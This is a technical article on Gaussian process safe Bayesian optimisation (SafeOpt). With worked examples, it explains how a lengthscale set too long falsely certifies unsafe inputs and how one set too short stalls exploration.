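# Lengthscale misspecification and overconfident extrapolation in Gaussian process safe exploration

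## How a Gaussian process decides which untested inputs are safe

Safe exploration is the task of improving a system by trial and error when some of the possible trials would do unacceptable harm. The learner starts with a few settings that work tolerably and looks for better ones. Because it cannot try a setting to find out whether it is dangerous, it needs a model that uses past trials to predict the results of untried ones, with a margin of error. The usual model is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input. Those predictions depend heavily on the lengthscale, the distance over which the model assumes the unknown function's values stay correlated. Users usually have to choose the lengthscale before they have much data to base it on.

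In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021), an algorithm tuned the position controller of a small quadrotor by flying it. In each trial the drone had to shift its position by one metre, and the algorithm received a score for how closely it followed the command. In one experiment the algorithm adjusted a time constant and a damping ratio, and "safe" meant only that the score stayed above a limit derived from the starting controller. Shorter time constants make the drone more aggressive, which tends to raise the score. The algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, but controllers that aggressive amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The score had fallen abruptly, which the model's assumptions had ruled out. With a second constraint, on how fast the drone may rotate, the algorithm stopped before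 reaching the dangerous settings.

An unknown function f maps each input to a value, here controller settings to a score. Trying an input x returns a noisy measurement y = f(x) + noise, and every trial must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form. One of its applications was spinal-cord stimulation, where a bad electrode configuration can hurt the patient. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, and its variants have since run on quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

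### From measurements to predictions

A GP treats the values of f at any finite collection of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. The kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the lengthscale. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. So a measurement carries a lot of information about inputs well within ℓ of it and almost none about inputs beyond 3ℓ.

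After t trials at inputs x₁, …, xₜ, and with a prior mean of zero, the model's prediction at an untested input x has mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ is the list of measured values, kₜ(x) is the list of covariances between x and each tested input, and Kₜ is the t × t table of covariances among the tested inputs. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x), which is 1 for the kernel above, and falls by an amount that depends on how strongly x correlates with the tested inputs.

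The measurement yₜ appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so with a fixed kernel, the model's uncertainty depends on which inputs were tested, not on the measured values. Even a very surprising measurement moves the mean but does not widen the error margin anywhere.

### The norm, and why it depends on the lengthscale

To turn σₜ(x) into a margin of error that provably contains f, the theory needs some limit on how badly behaved f can be. It states that limit through the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can represent with finite complexity. Picture a kernel bump k(·, x₁) centred at some input, of width roughly ℓ. Add up many such bumps with weights α₁, α₂, and so on. The sums, together with their limits, make up the RKHS. The squared norm of a sum is

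‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and a function that needs large weights pulling against each other has a large norm. The norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on ‖f‖.

The same function has a different norm under each lengthscale. Suppose f equals 1 at one input and 0 at another input 0.1 away. Its norm is then at least 1/√(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value between the two inputs. This lower bound is 1.01 for ℓ = 0.05, 5.05 for ℓ = 0.5, and about 10 for ℓ = 1. It grows with the lengthscale because wide bumps can produce a sharp drop only by nearly cancelling each other, which requires large weights.

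There is a matching limit on slope. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, point out that the difference between two values of f can be no larger than ‖f‖ times a quantity that depends only on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel this means that f can never be steeper than ‖f‖/ℓ. Choosing ℓ and B therefore amounts to asserting, among other things, that the unknown function has no slope above B/ℓ. (The assertion is stronger than that: plenty of functions respect the slope limit and still have a norm above B.)

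### The confidence bound

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved the bound that most analyses of safe exploration rely on. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and after every trial simultaneously,

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x), with βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R measures the size of the noise, and the theorem assumes that extreme noise values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The term γₜ is the information gain, defined below. The theorem also fixes the model's noise setting λ at 1 + 2/T, where T is the total number of trials.

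The two parts of βₜ correspond to two sources of error. Even if every measurement were exact, the weighted sum μₜ(x) would differ from f(x) because the learner has seen f at only a few inputs. That error is at most ‖f‖σₜ(x), and hence at most Bσₜ(x). Measurement noise, weighted by the same sum, adds a second error, which the square-root term covers.

The bound requires f to lie in the RKHS of the kernel with the lengthscale in use, and to have norm at most B under that kernel. The theorem also assumes the kernel is fixed in advance, so it does not cover re-estimating ℓ from the data as trials come in. Chowdhury and Gopalan leave that case to future work.

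The probability 1 − δ is over the noise alone. The function f is fixed and can be any function with norm at most B, even one chosen by an adversary. In the Bayesian reading, f is instead a random draw from the GP. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) treat both cases in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* and observe that neither contains the other, because a random draw from the GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability one. A drone has one performance function, so the fixed-function reading is the relevant one for safety.

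The norm condition is much easier to state than to check. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable B, the bound on the RKHS norm, from what they normally know about a system, such as how fast a quantity can change or how noisy a sensor is.

The size of βₜ also matters in practice. Sui and colleagues used an older multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues, which in the notation here is √(2B² + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ)). (Both papers write β under a square root and let B bound the squared norm, so their formulas look different.) With γₜ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the older formula gives a margin of at least 470 posterior standard deviations, whereas the noise term in Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula is about 4.2R. A margin that wide would certify almost no inputs as safe, and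 practitioners often fix β at 2 or 3 instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends replacing γₜ with a quantity computed from the inputs actually tried. This makes the noise term easy to evaluate during a run, but the formula still needs a bound on the norm.

### Information gain and regret

The information gain γₜ is the most that t measurements could reveal about f under the model. A set A of t inputs with covariance matrix K_A gives information ½ ln det(I + K_A/λ), and γₜ is the maximum over all such sets. γₜ levels off early under a long lengthscale, because a few measurements are enough to estimate the whole function, but keeps climbing under a short one, because each measurement is informative only about nearby inputs. For a squared-exponential kernel with fixed ℓ in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues show that γₜ grows no faster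 than (ln t)^(d+1).

The regret of a single trial is the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained, and cumulative regret R_T is the sum of those gaps over T trials. An algorithm is no-regret if R_T/T tends to zero. Standard guarantees relate regret to the information gain γ_T. For a fixed function, *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives the regret of the basic GP algorithm as growing like γ_T√T, up to logarithmic factors. If γ_T grows more slowly than √T, average regret tends to zero. In safe exploration, the fair comparison is with the best value that a cautious learner could reach, because the best input overall may lie beyond an unsafe region that the learner cannot safely cross.

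### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt works on a finite set of candidate inputs, typically a grid. It starts from a seed set S₀ of inputs already known to be safe, such as a sluggish but stable controller, because without one it would have no permissible first trial.

1. **Bounds.** Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every input and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call the ends of the result lcb(x) and ucb(x), the lower and upper confidence bounds. Because of the intersection, lcb never falls and ucb never rises.
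2. **Safe set.** Collect the inputs that the current bounds certify as having f(x) ≥ h. Only these are eligible for a trial.
3. **Expanders.** Within the safe set, find the inputs whose measurement might enlarge it. An input counts as an expander if a true value as high as its ucb would certify at least one new input.
4. **Maximizers.** Within the safe set, find the inputs that might still be the best, meaning those whose ucb is at least as high as the largest lcb in the safe set.
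5. **Next trial.** Among all expanders and maximizers, try the input with the widest interval, add the measurement to the data, and start again.

The loop can stop once the confidence interval at every expander and maximizer is narrower than a tolerance ε. The recommended setting is then the safe input with the highest lcb.

Evaluating expanders helps the search avoid getting stuck at local optima. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler method that only pursued high values inside the safe set. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped inputs near the edge of the set that had mediocre values but would have enlarged the set.

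They guarantee that, if the norm bound and the slope limit L are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ no trial ever falls below h, and after a finite number of trials the recommendation is within ε of the best value among the safely reachable inputs. The safely reachable set starts as S₀ and grows by adding every input that the slope limit would certify if f were known to within ε on the current set, until there are no more inputs to add.

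SafeOpt very rarely sampled below the threshold in the synthetic tests. But Sui and colleagues drew the test functions from the same GP that the algorithm used as its model, so the tests confirm the theory under ideal conditions and do not show the effect of a wrong lengthscale.

### Two rules for extending the safe set

Step 2 does not specify how a bound certifies an untested input as safe. Researchers use two rules, which differ in how much they rely on the lengthscale.

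The Lipschitz rule is the one in the original SafeOpt. It assumes a known constant L such that f changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. An untested input x′ joins the safe set if some already certified input x satisfies

lcb(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance. In words: take the lowest plausible value at x, subtract the steepest possible descent on the way to x′, and check that the result still clears the threshold. The safe set grows outward from certified points, and L controls the size of each step.

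The lengthscale still matters under this rule. The algorithm may have certified x without measuring it, in which case lcb(x) is a GP prediction and is affected by any error in ℓ. But if L comes from independent knowledge, such as the physics of the system, it limits how far a single step can wrongly extend the safe set.

The GP-only rule drops L. Berkenkamp and colleagues define the safe set as

S = S₀ ∪ {x : lcb(x) ≥ h},

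with lcb(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) taken straight from the current model, and with the same test for each constraint if there are several. Their reason is practical. A wrong L makes the algorithm either timid or unsafe, and the kernel already encodes an assumption about smoothness that they find easier to specify. Sui and colleagues had already noted that one could certify inputs this way, by setting L to infinity in a modified version of their rule. The variant without a Lipschitz constant became especially popular in robotics. (Fiedler and colleagues later went the other way and built safe sets that do not use the GP at all.)

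Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if the confidence bound holds, the GP-only rule still keeps every trial safe with probability at least 1 − δ. However, they no longer have a proof that the algorithm eventually explores everything it safely could.

A small calculation shows how much now rests on ℓ. Take a squared-exponential kernel, a threshold of h = 0, a fixed β, and one noise-free measurement y > 0. The formulas above reduce to μ(x) = k·y and σ(x) = √(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value between x and the tested input. The rule then certifies every input within a distance of

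ℓ√(ln(1 + y²/β²)).

With y = 1 and β = 2, the certified radius is 0.47ℓ. The same measurement therefore gives a radius of 0.024 for ℓ = 0.05 and 0.24 for ℓ = 0.5. Under the GP-only rule, only ℓ sets the scale of the extrapolation, whereas the Lipschitz rule would give a radius of y/L whatever the lengthscale.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this rule on the drone, with β = 2 and ℓ = 0.05 fixed before the first flight. In an experiment with a simpler controller, each of the two gains could vary over a range of 0.7, which deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. None of the algorithm's 30 flights was unsafe. The experiment that ended in a crash used the same lengthscale. The outcomes differed because the simpler controller's score penalized high gains and so declined smoothly towards the dangerous settings, while the other score did not.

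### What "misspecified" means for one fixed function

A single fixed function has no true lengthscale. The drone's score varies gently in some places and sharply in others, and ℓ is a parameter of the model, not a property of the drone. We therefore define misspecification by whether the confidence bound's conditions hold. A lengthscale is *misspecified*, for a given f and B, if the norm of f under the kernel with that lengthscale exceeds B, or if f lies outside that kernel's RKHS.

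With the wrong ℓ, the true function can fall outside the RKHS or have a norm above B. Fiedler and colleagues stress that choosing the right family of kernels is not enough, since a function in the RKHS of one squared-exponential kernel can fall outside the RKHS of another with a different ℓ. Sui and colleagues note that on a finite grid, the norm is always finite for any universal kernel (one rich enough to approximate every continuous function), but it can still be far above B. If the drone's score jumps at the point where it starts to crash, then on a continuous range of settings no choice of ℓ brings the score into the RKHS of a usual kernel, because that RKHS contains only continuous functions.

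Misspecification depends on both ℓ and B. For the earlier function that drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1, if B = 2, then ℓ = 0.5 is misspecified because the function's norm at that lengthscale is at least 5.05, while ℓ = 0.05 may be fine. Raising B to 6 might make ℓ = 0.5 valid, but it would widen the intervals everywhere. Under misspecification, the intervals may still contain f, by luck or because β was large, but the user no longer has a guarantee that they do.

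Shortening ℓ also has a drawback, because it slightly raises the norm for flat stretches, where narrow bumps need more total weight to hold a level. For example, a function equal to 1 at two inputs 0.1 apart has a norm of at least 1.00 under ℓ = 0.5 and at least 1.33 under ℓ = 0.05. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise erring towards short lengthscales, arguing that this preserves safety and reduces only efficiency. That is right for sharp drops, where a shorter ℓ lowers the norm, and it holds for flat stretches as long as B leaves room for the increase.

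## Why a lengthscale that is too long makes unexplored regions look safe

The GP-only rule certifies an untested input x as safe when μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. If the lengthscale ℓ is too long, the mean μ extends measured values too far from where the learner obtained them, the standard deviation σ grows too slowly with distance, and the multiplier β is too small.

A safe learner starts from inputs with values above h and tries only inputs whose values it predicts will also be above h. It therefore extrapolates from good values, and all three errors push the lower bound up. In principle, a long lengthscale could also make the learner too cautious, if it extrapolated bad values to good inputs.

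### One function under several lengthscales

Take the function

f(x) = 1.1·exp(−x²/2) − 0.74·exp(−(x−2)²/2)

with the threshold h = 0. It equals 1.00 at x = 0, crosses zero at x ≈ 1.20 and stays negative from there on, with a low of −0.63 near x = 2.3. Since f is a sum of two kernel bumps of lengthscale 1, its norm at ℓ = 1 follows from the double sum given earlier: ‖f‖² = 1.1² + 0.74² − 2·1.1·0.74·e⁻² = 1.54, so ‖f‖ = 1.24.

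Suppose the measurements have no noise and the user assumes B = 2. The noise term in β is then zero, so β = B = 2. With ℓ = 1, the confidence bound holds with some margin.

The learner measures y = 1 at x = 0. By the formula derived earlier, the GP-only rule then certifies a radius of ℓ√(ln(1 + y²/β²)), or 0.47ℓ. For any lengthscale, the certified region ends where the assumed correlation with the tested input falls to 0.894, so the radius grows in proportion to ℓ. The table shows the result for four lengthscales and the model's prediction at x = 1.5, where the true value is −0.30.

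| ℓ | Certified radius | True f at right-hand edge | μ at x = 1.5 | 2σ at x = 1.5 | Lower bound at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.89 | −1.57 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.31 | −0.56 |
| 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.10 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.89 | −0.55 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

With ℓ = 1, the certified region ends well short of the unsafe region. At ℓ ≈ 2.5, the certified region's radius reaches 1.20 and it begins to include unsafe points. With ℓ = 4, more than a third of the certified stretch to the right of the measurement is unsafe.

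After one noise-free measurement, μ and σ depend on distance only through r/ℓ, so the certified radius is proportional to ℓ for any h and any fixed β. Multiplying ℓ by four therefore multiplies the radius by four.

Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, made the same fourfold change in simulated mobile networks. Their algorithms, which used β = 2 and normally ℓ = 1, adjusted the tilt and beamwidth of antennas while keeping enough users covered. They write that ℓ = 4 narrows the intervals near the observations, widens the safe region and raises the risk of selecting unsafe points.

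### How much each error contributes

At x = 1.5, moving from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 4 raises the lower bound from −1.57 to 0.21. Changing only the mean to its ℓ = 4 value would give a lower bound of −0.96, and changing only the standard deviation would give −0.40, so neither error alone would have been enough to certify this input. The standard deviation accounts for about two thirds of the total change.

The margin's share is even larger close to the measurement. For small r, the mean falls from its measured value by about r²/2ℓ², while the margin βσ grows like βr/ℓ. The margin is therefore almost all that keeps the learner from going further at first, and a lengthscale four times too long makes the margin grow a quarter as fast.

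The shrinking of β matters less because it affects only the noise term, R√(2(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), through the information gain γₜ. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) shows that the standard upper bound on information gain for the squared-exponential kernel is proportional to 1/ℓᵈ in d dimensions. A lengthscale four times too long therefore cuts this bound to a quarter in one dimension and to 1/256 in four.

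Suppose γₜ should be 8 but the overlong lengthscale gives 2. With δ = 0.05, the noise term falls from 4.9R to 3.5R. For B = 2 and R = 0.1, β drops about 6 percent, from 2.49 to 2.35. β drops more when the noise term dominates B and the run is long, but the noise term cannot fall below 2.8R at this δ. A user who fixes β at 2 avoids this error but not the other two. Replacing γₜ with a quantity computed from the inputs tried, as Fiedler and colleagues recommend, does not remove the error, because that quantity comes from the covariance table Kₜ, whose entries depend on the same ℓ.

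### The slope limit

The slope limit B/ℓ from the previous section has a short derivation. In an RKHS, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel bump k(·, x). The difference between two values is therefore the inner product of f with the difference between two bumps, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖ = ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves this for every kernel and calls it folklore. For the squared-exponential kernel, 2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²) is at most r²/ℓ², because 1 − e⁻ᵘ never exceeds u. Hence

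|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B·|x − x′|/ℓ.

Overstating ℓ fourfold without changing B cuts the maximum permitted slope to a quarter. In the example, f is steepest at x = 1, where its slope is −1.12. With B = 2, the limit on the slope's magnitude is 2 for ℓ = 1, which f satisfies, and 0.5 for ℓ = 4, which f exceeds by more than a factor of two.

This also explains the size of the certified region. A function that starts at 1 and falls by at most 0.5 per unit stays above zero until x = 2, close to the limit of 1.89 that the GP-only rule certified with ℓ = 4. In general, the certified radius after one noise-free measurement is slightly less than yℓ/β, so the GP-only rule behaves much like a Lipschitz rule with L = β/ℓ. A user who would hesitate to assume L = 0.5 for an unknown system may accept ℓ = 4 and β = 2 without noticing that this is nearly the same assumption.

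### Extrapolating a trend

One measurement gives the model a level but no direction. With two, a long lengthscale does more damage, because the model extrapolates a trend.

Suppose the learner has also measured the same function at x = −0.5, where f = 0.94. The measured values rise slightly from left to right, from 0.94 to 1.00. With ℓ = 1, the second measurement moves the right-hand edge of the certified region from 0.47 to 0.62, which is still comfortably safe. With ℓ = 4, it moves the edge from 1.89 to about 3.5, so the region includes the whole bottom of the trough. At x = 1.5 the model predicts 1.08 ± 0.25, but the true value is −0.30, which is eleven posterior standard deviations lower.

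The slope limit guarantees positive values only up to x = 2, so it cannot explain an edge at 3.5. The norm bound also limits curvature. For the squared-exponential kernel, applying the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the second derivative gives |f″(x)| ≤ √3·B/ℓ². This limit is 3.46 for ℓ = 1 and 0.22 for ℓ = 4, while the true function reaches a curvature of about 1.4. With curvature limited to 0.22, a function that has just risen by 0.06 over half a unit cannot turn downward and reach zero before about x = 3.4.

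The threshold of ℓ ≈ 2.5 from the single measurement was too high. With both measurements, false certificates begin at ℓ ≈ 1.7. At ℓ = 1.75, the function's maximum slope of 1.12 is still within the slope limit of 1.14, yet the rule certifies inputs up to 1.26, including some unsafe ones. The function breaks the curvature limit, which has fallen to 1.13. A user who checks a proposed lengthscale only against the system's steepest possible slope can therefore accept one that is too long.

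The quadrotor's score, which tended to rise with more aggressive settings before its abrupt fall, had a similar shape.

### Why safe measurements do not expose the error

The measurements in this example favour ℓ = 4 even though it is wrong. The model with ℓ = 4 gives the pair of values 0.94 and 1.00 a probability density 3.5 times as high as the model with ℓ = 1 does, because a slowly varying function tends to produce nearly equal values at nearby points. The norm bound B = 2 does not rule out ℓ = 4 either, because under that lengthscale a function can pass through both points with a norm as small as 1.09.

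SafeOpt favors points with wide confidence intervals, so it would next try the far edge of the certified region, near x = 3.5, and measure about −0.24. This unsafe trial would give the first evidence against the lengthscale, because the smallest norm consistent with all three values would then be 2.8, above the assumed bound B = 2.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, show the same thing with a fitted lengthscale. Their function is almost linear except for one bump that contains the maximum. They started from a prior that favoured short lengthscales and updated it with measurements chosen by a standard optimizer. Most of the probability moved to lengthscales much longer than the true one, and the two-standard-deviation band did not contain the bump.

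They attribute the failure to the model, not the estimation method. Functions drawn from a GP with this type of kernel vary at a similar rate everywhere, so the model treats the rate in one region as evidence about every other region. A fixed function in the RKHS need not behave that way. Their optimizer could try any input and merely missed the best one. A safe learner is even less likely to see the bump, because it collects data from the part of the domain where nothing has yet gone wrong.

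### Whether a larger β can repair the error

Raising β widens intervals that are too narrow. With one measurement and ℓ = 4, raising β from 2 to 3.3 reduces the certified radius to 1.20 and eliminates the false certificates. After the second measurement, eliminating them requires a β of about 12.5. That value would have been very restrictive at the start, since it reduces the radius after the first measurement to 0.32, less than the correctly specified model allowed.

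The required multiplier jumps because, under ℓ = 4, the function has no finite norm at all. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives the exact norm of a Gaussian bump under a squared-exponential kernel of a different width. In the notation used here, the bump exp(−x²/2) has squared norm

1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)) for ℓ < √2,

and lies outside the RKHS for every ℓ ≥ √2. The squared norm is 1 at ℓ = 1, 1.11 at ℓ = 1.2, 3.57 at ℓ = 1.4 and 28.8 at ℓ = 1.414. A lengthscale only 42 percent longer than the bump's own is enough to make every finite B wrong.

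The norm grows faster with more inputs, because the formula for the squared norm is raised to the power d, the number of inputs. At ℓ = 1.4, a bump in four dimensions has norm 12.8, compared with 1.9 in one dimension.

The squared RKHS norm adds up the function's energy at each frequency ω, divided by the weight the kernel gives that frequency. For the squared-exponential kernel, the weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), so a long lengthscale gives high frequencies very little weight. The bump's energy falls off like exp(−ω²), so the ratio of energy to weight scales as exp(−ω²(1 − ℓ²/2)). This stops decaying once ℓ² reaches 2, so the sum diverges.

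The example function behaves in the same way. Its norm exceeds the assumed B = 2 once ℓ passes about 1.38, and becomes infinite at 1.41. Under the earlier definition of misspecification, the guarantee no longer holds beyond 1.38, although false certificates appear only at about 1.7 with two measurements and 2.5 with one. At ℓ = 2, the interval from the single measurement still contains f everywhere, but no theorem guarantees this.

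Restricting the inputs to a bounded range does not help. Minh's result holds on any domain that contains an open region, however small, because functions in this RKHS are so smooth that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. On a finite grid the norm is finite, but under ℓ = 4 it grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

Zhang and Zhao (2011) prove in *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the function spaces of squared-exponential kernels are strictly nested. Every function in the space for a long lengthscale also belongs to the space for any shorter one, but not the reverse. Shortening ℓ can therefore raise a function's norm but can never remove the function from the space, whereas lengthening ℓ can. This is the strongest theoretical reason for erring on the short side with this kernel.

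### Matérn kernels

The Matérn kernels have an additional parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. The roughest one in common use, with ν = 1/2, is the exponential kernel exp(−r/ℓ). As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

*Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters* (2019) states that, for a fixed ν and on a suitable domain, the RKHS of a Matérn kernel is the same Sobolev space (a space of functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives) whatever the lengthscale. Changing the lengthscale changes a function's norm by at most a constant factor. So if f has a finite norm under the right lengthscale, it also has a finite norm under a wrong one, and some larger B restores the guarantee.

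Zhang and Zhao's results give the size of the factor. For the exponential kernel with ordinary Euclidean distance, a lengthscale that is c times too long multiplies the norm by at most √c. A fourfold error therefore at most doubles it, in any number of dimensions. For the other Matérn kernels, their test, which compares the weights that two kernels give to each frequency, yields a factor of at most c to the power ν. After a fourfold error the worst cases are:

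- a doubling of the norm for ν = 1/2
- a factor of 8 for ν = 3/2
- a factor of 32 for ν = 5/2

The factor has no upper limit as ν grows, which agrees with the absence of any valid B for the squared-exponential kernel.

With the exponential kernel, a larger β can offset a longer lengthscale. One noise-free measurement certifies a radius of (ℓ/2)·ln(1 + y²/β²), which is 0.11 for y = 1, ℓ = 1 and β = 2. Raising ℓ to 4 increases the radius to 0.45, and doubling β to 4 then reduces it to 0.12. This robustness comes with a much weaker assumption about f, because the exponential kernel imposes no slope limit. The permitted change over a distance r is B√(2r/ℓ), which is very steep for small r, so even a correct model certifies little from one measurement.

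In practice, increasing B to compensate for a long ℓ requires knowing how far off ℓ is, and a user who knew that could correct ℓ instead. A Matérn kernel does not make a long lengthscale safe if B is unchanged. Fiedler and colleagues recorded safety violations with a Matérn lengthscale four times too long, even though they gave the algorithm the correct norm for the original lengthscale. But with a Matérn kernel a sufficient B does exist, so a user with an upper limit on the error in ℓ can calculate a margin that covers it.

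### How the error enters the Lipschitz version of SafeOpt

The original SafeOpt uses a separate slope limit L to extend the safe set from certified inputs. A wrong ℓ can still affect this extension through the lower bound lcb(x) at inputs that the learner has certified but not tested.

The same function illustrates this. Let L = 1.12, which is correct, and let the learner use ℓ = 4 and β = 2.

1. The learner measures 1.00 at x = 0. The rule certifies every input within 1/1.12 = 0.89 on either side. This is right, since f(0.89) = 0.34.
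2. The intervals at the two ends are equally wide, so either may come next. Suppose the learner tries x = −0.89 and measures 0.73.
3. The model sees a rise from 0.73 to 1.00 and extends it to the right. At x = 0.89, which the learner has certified but not tested, the lower bound becomes 1.08, more than three times the true value.
4. The rule starts from that bound and certifies a further 1.08/1.12 = 0.96, up to x = 1.85. The true value there is −0.53.

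With ℓ = 1, the lower bound at x = 0.89 would have been negative after the same two measurements, and the safe set would not have grown to the right until the learner tested an input there.

A false lower bound also invalidates the safety proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor paper proves safety for the Lipschitz version by induction. The starting set is safe by assumption, and each later set is safe if the lower bounds at the points of the previous set were correct. If one of those bounds is false, the inputs it certifies may be unsafe, and they can then be used to certify others. A correct L limits each step to lcb(x)/L, but that limit is too large when lcb(x) is too high.

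Fiedler and colleagues prevent this by expanding the safe set only from measured values. In their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), an input x′ joins the safe set if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is the value measured at a tested input x and E is a known limit on the size of the noise. In the example, with E = 0, the measurement at x = −0.89 certifies only inputs within 0.65 of it, and the right-hand edge stays at 0.89. The lengthscale then affects which safe input the learner tries next, but not which inputs count as safe.

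## Why a lengthscale that is too short stops exploration

Under the GP-only rule, the certified region shrinks in proportion to ℓ. This example uses the same function as before, again with h = 0, β = 2 and noise-free measurements. With ℓ = 0.2, the measurement y = 1.00 at x = 0 certifies a radius of 0.2·√(ln 1.25) = 0.094, although the function is safe everywhere to the left of x ≈ 1.20.

### A stall on a grid

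If SafeOpt's candidate inputs are 0.1 apart, the nearest ones lie just outside the certified radius. At x = 0.1 the model predicts 0.88 ± 0.94, so the lower bound is −0.06 and the rule rejects the input. By symmetry it also rejects x = −0.1. The true values are 0.97 at x = 0.1 and 1.01 at x = −0.1.

The safe set could still grow if it contained an expander. Under the GP-only rule, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) tests whether an input is an expander by adding a hypothetical noise-free measurement there, equal to the input's upper confidence bound. After a noise-free trial at x = 0, the upper bound equals the value already measured, so the hypothetical measurement adds no information. The safe set therefore has no expanders and never grows beyond its first point.

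Starting from a different point would not have helped, because a single measurement must be at least 1.066 to certify a neighbour 0.1 away as safe, and this function peaks at 1.014, near x = −0.15.

Measurement noise delays the stall but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the first trial, the upper bound at x = 0 is 2, which is high enough to make x = 0 an expander. Each repeated trial lowers that bound, and if the errors roughly average out, it drops below 1.066 after about nine trials.

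This kind of stall depends on the grid spacing as well as on ℓ. At the current spacing, a measurement of y = 1 certifies a neighbour only if ℓ ≥ 0.21, so ℓ = 0.2 is just too short. Halving the spacing to 0.05 also removes the stall, because the first measurement then certifies x = 0.05, and a second measurement there reveals the slope and extends the region to 0.18.

### Smaller steps near the threshold

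The certified radius is roughly ℓy/β, so steps shrink as measured values approach the threshold. With ℓ = 0.2, a single measurement certifies a radius of 0.094 at x = 0, 0.071 at x = 0.5, 0.022 at x = 1 and 0.011 at x = 1.1.

Close to the edge, the function falls with a slope of about 1.07, so y is about 1.07 times the remaining distance. Each step based on the latest measurement alone then covers about 11 percent of that distance with ℓ = 0.2, and 54 percent with ℓ = 1. Halving the distance takes about six steps in the first case and one in the second. (Earlier measurements nearby lengthen the steps somewhat, since they help to determine the slope.)

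Even a correct model slows down near the threshold, as it should. With ℓ = 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, a single measurement no longer certifies the next candidate once y falls below about 0.2, just beyond x = 1.0, so the run ends a little short of the true edge. With ℓ = 0.2, the run never gets past its starting point.

### Three outcomes, and how to recognise them

In the mildest case, the safe set keeps growing, but slowly, and the run uses more trials than necessary. This happened on the quadrotor, for the controller with a time constant and a damping ratio. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a cautious lengthscale, ℓ = 0.05, and a cautious scale for the score. They report that these settings turned out to be conservative for the real system and required more flights. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in general, overly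 conservative kernel settings sharply reduce sample efficiency, while settings that overestimate smoothness risk violations.

The second outcome is the complete stall described above, where no expanders remain and the safe set is still the one the user supplied.

In the third case, the algorithm converges, but to the best input in a region that is too small. Suppose the user knows that x = −1.1 and x = −1.0 are safe, and the grid spacing is again 0.1. The learner measures 0.59 and 0.66 at these inputs. Under ℓ = 0.2, the lower bound is −0.02 at x = −0.9 and even lower at x = −1.2, so the rule rejects both. The algorithm recommends x = −1.0, with a value of 0.66. The best value on the grid is 1.01, and no unsafe input lies between x = −1.0 and that peak. With ℓ = 1, the measurement at x = −1.0 would have certified inputs up to −0.68, and similar steps would have led to −0.7, then −0.3, then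 the peak.

Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that exploration can stop early when a poorly chosen initial set is combined with a conservative exploration setting. This is easy to miss because the algorithm terminates normally and reports a small remaining uncertainty. The convergence guarantee does not rule it out, because the guarantee does not cover the GP-only rule.

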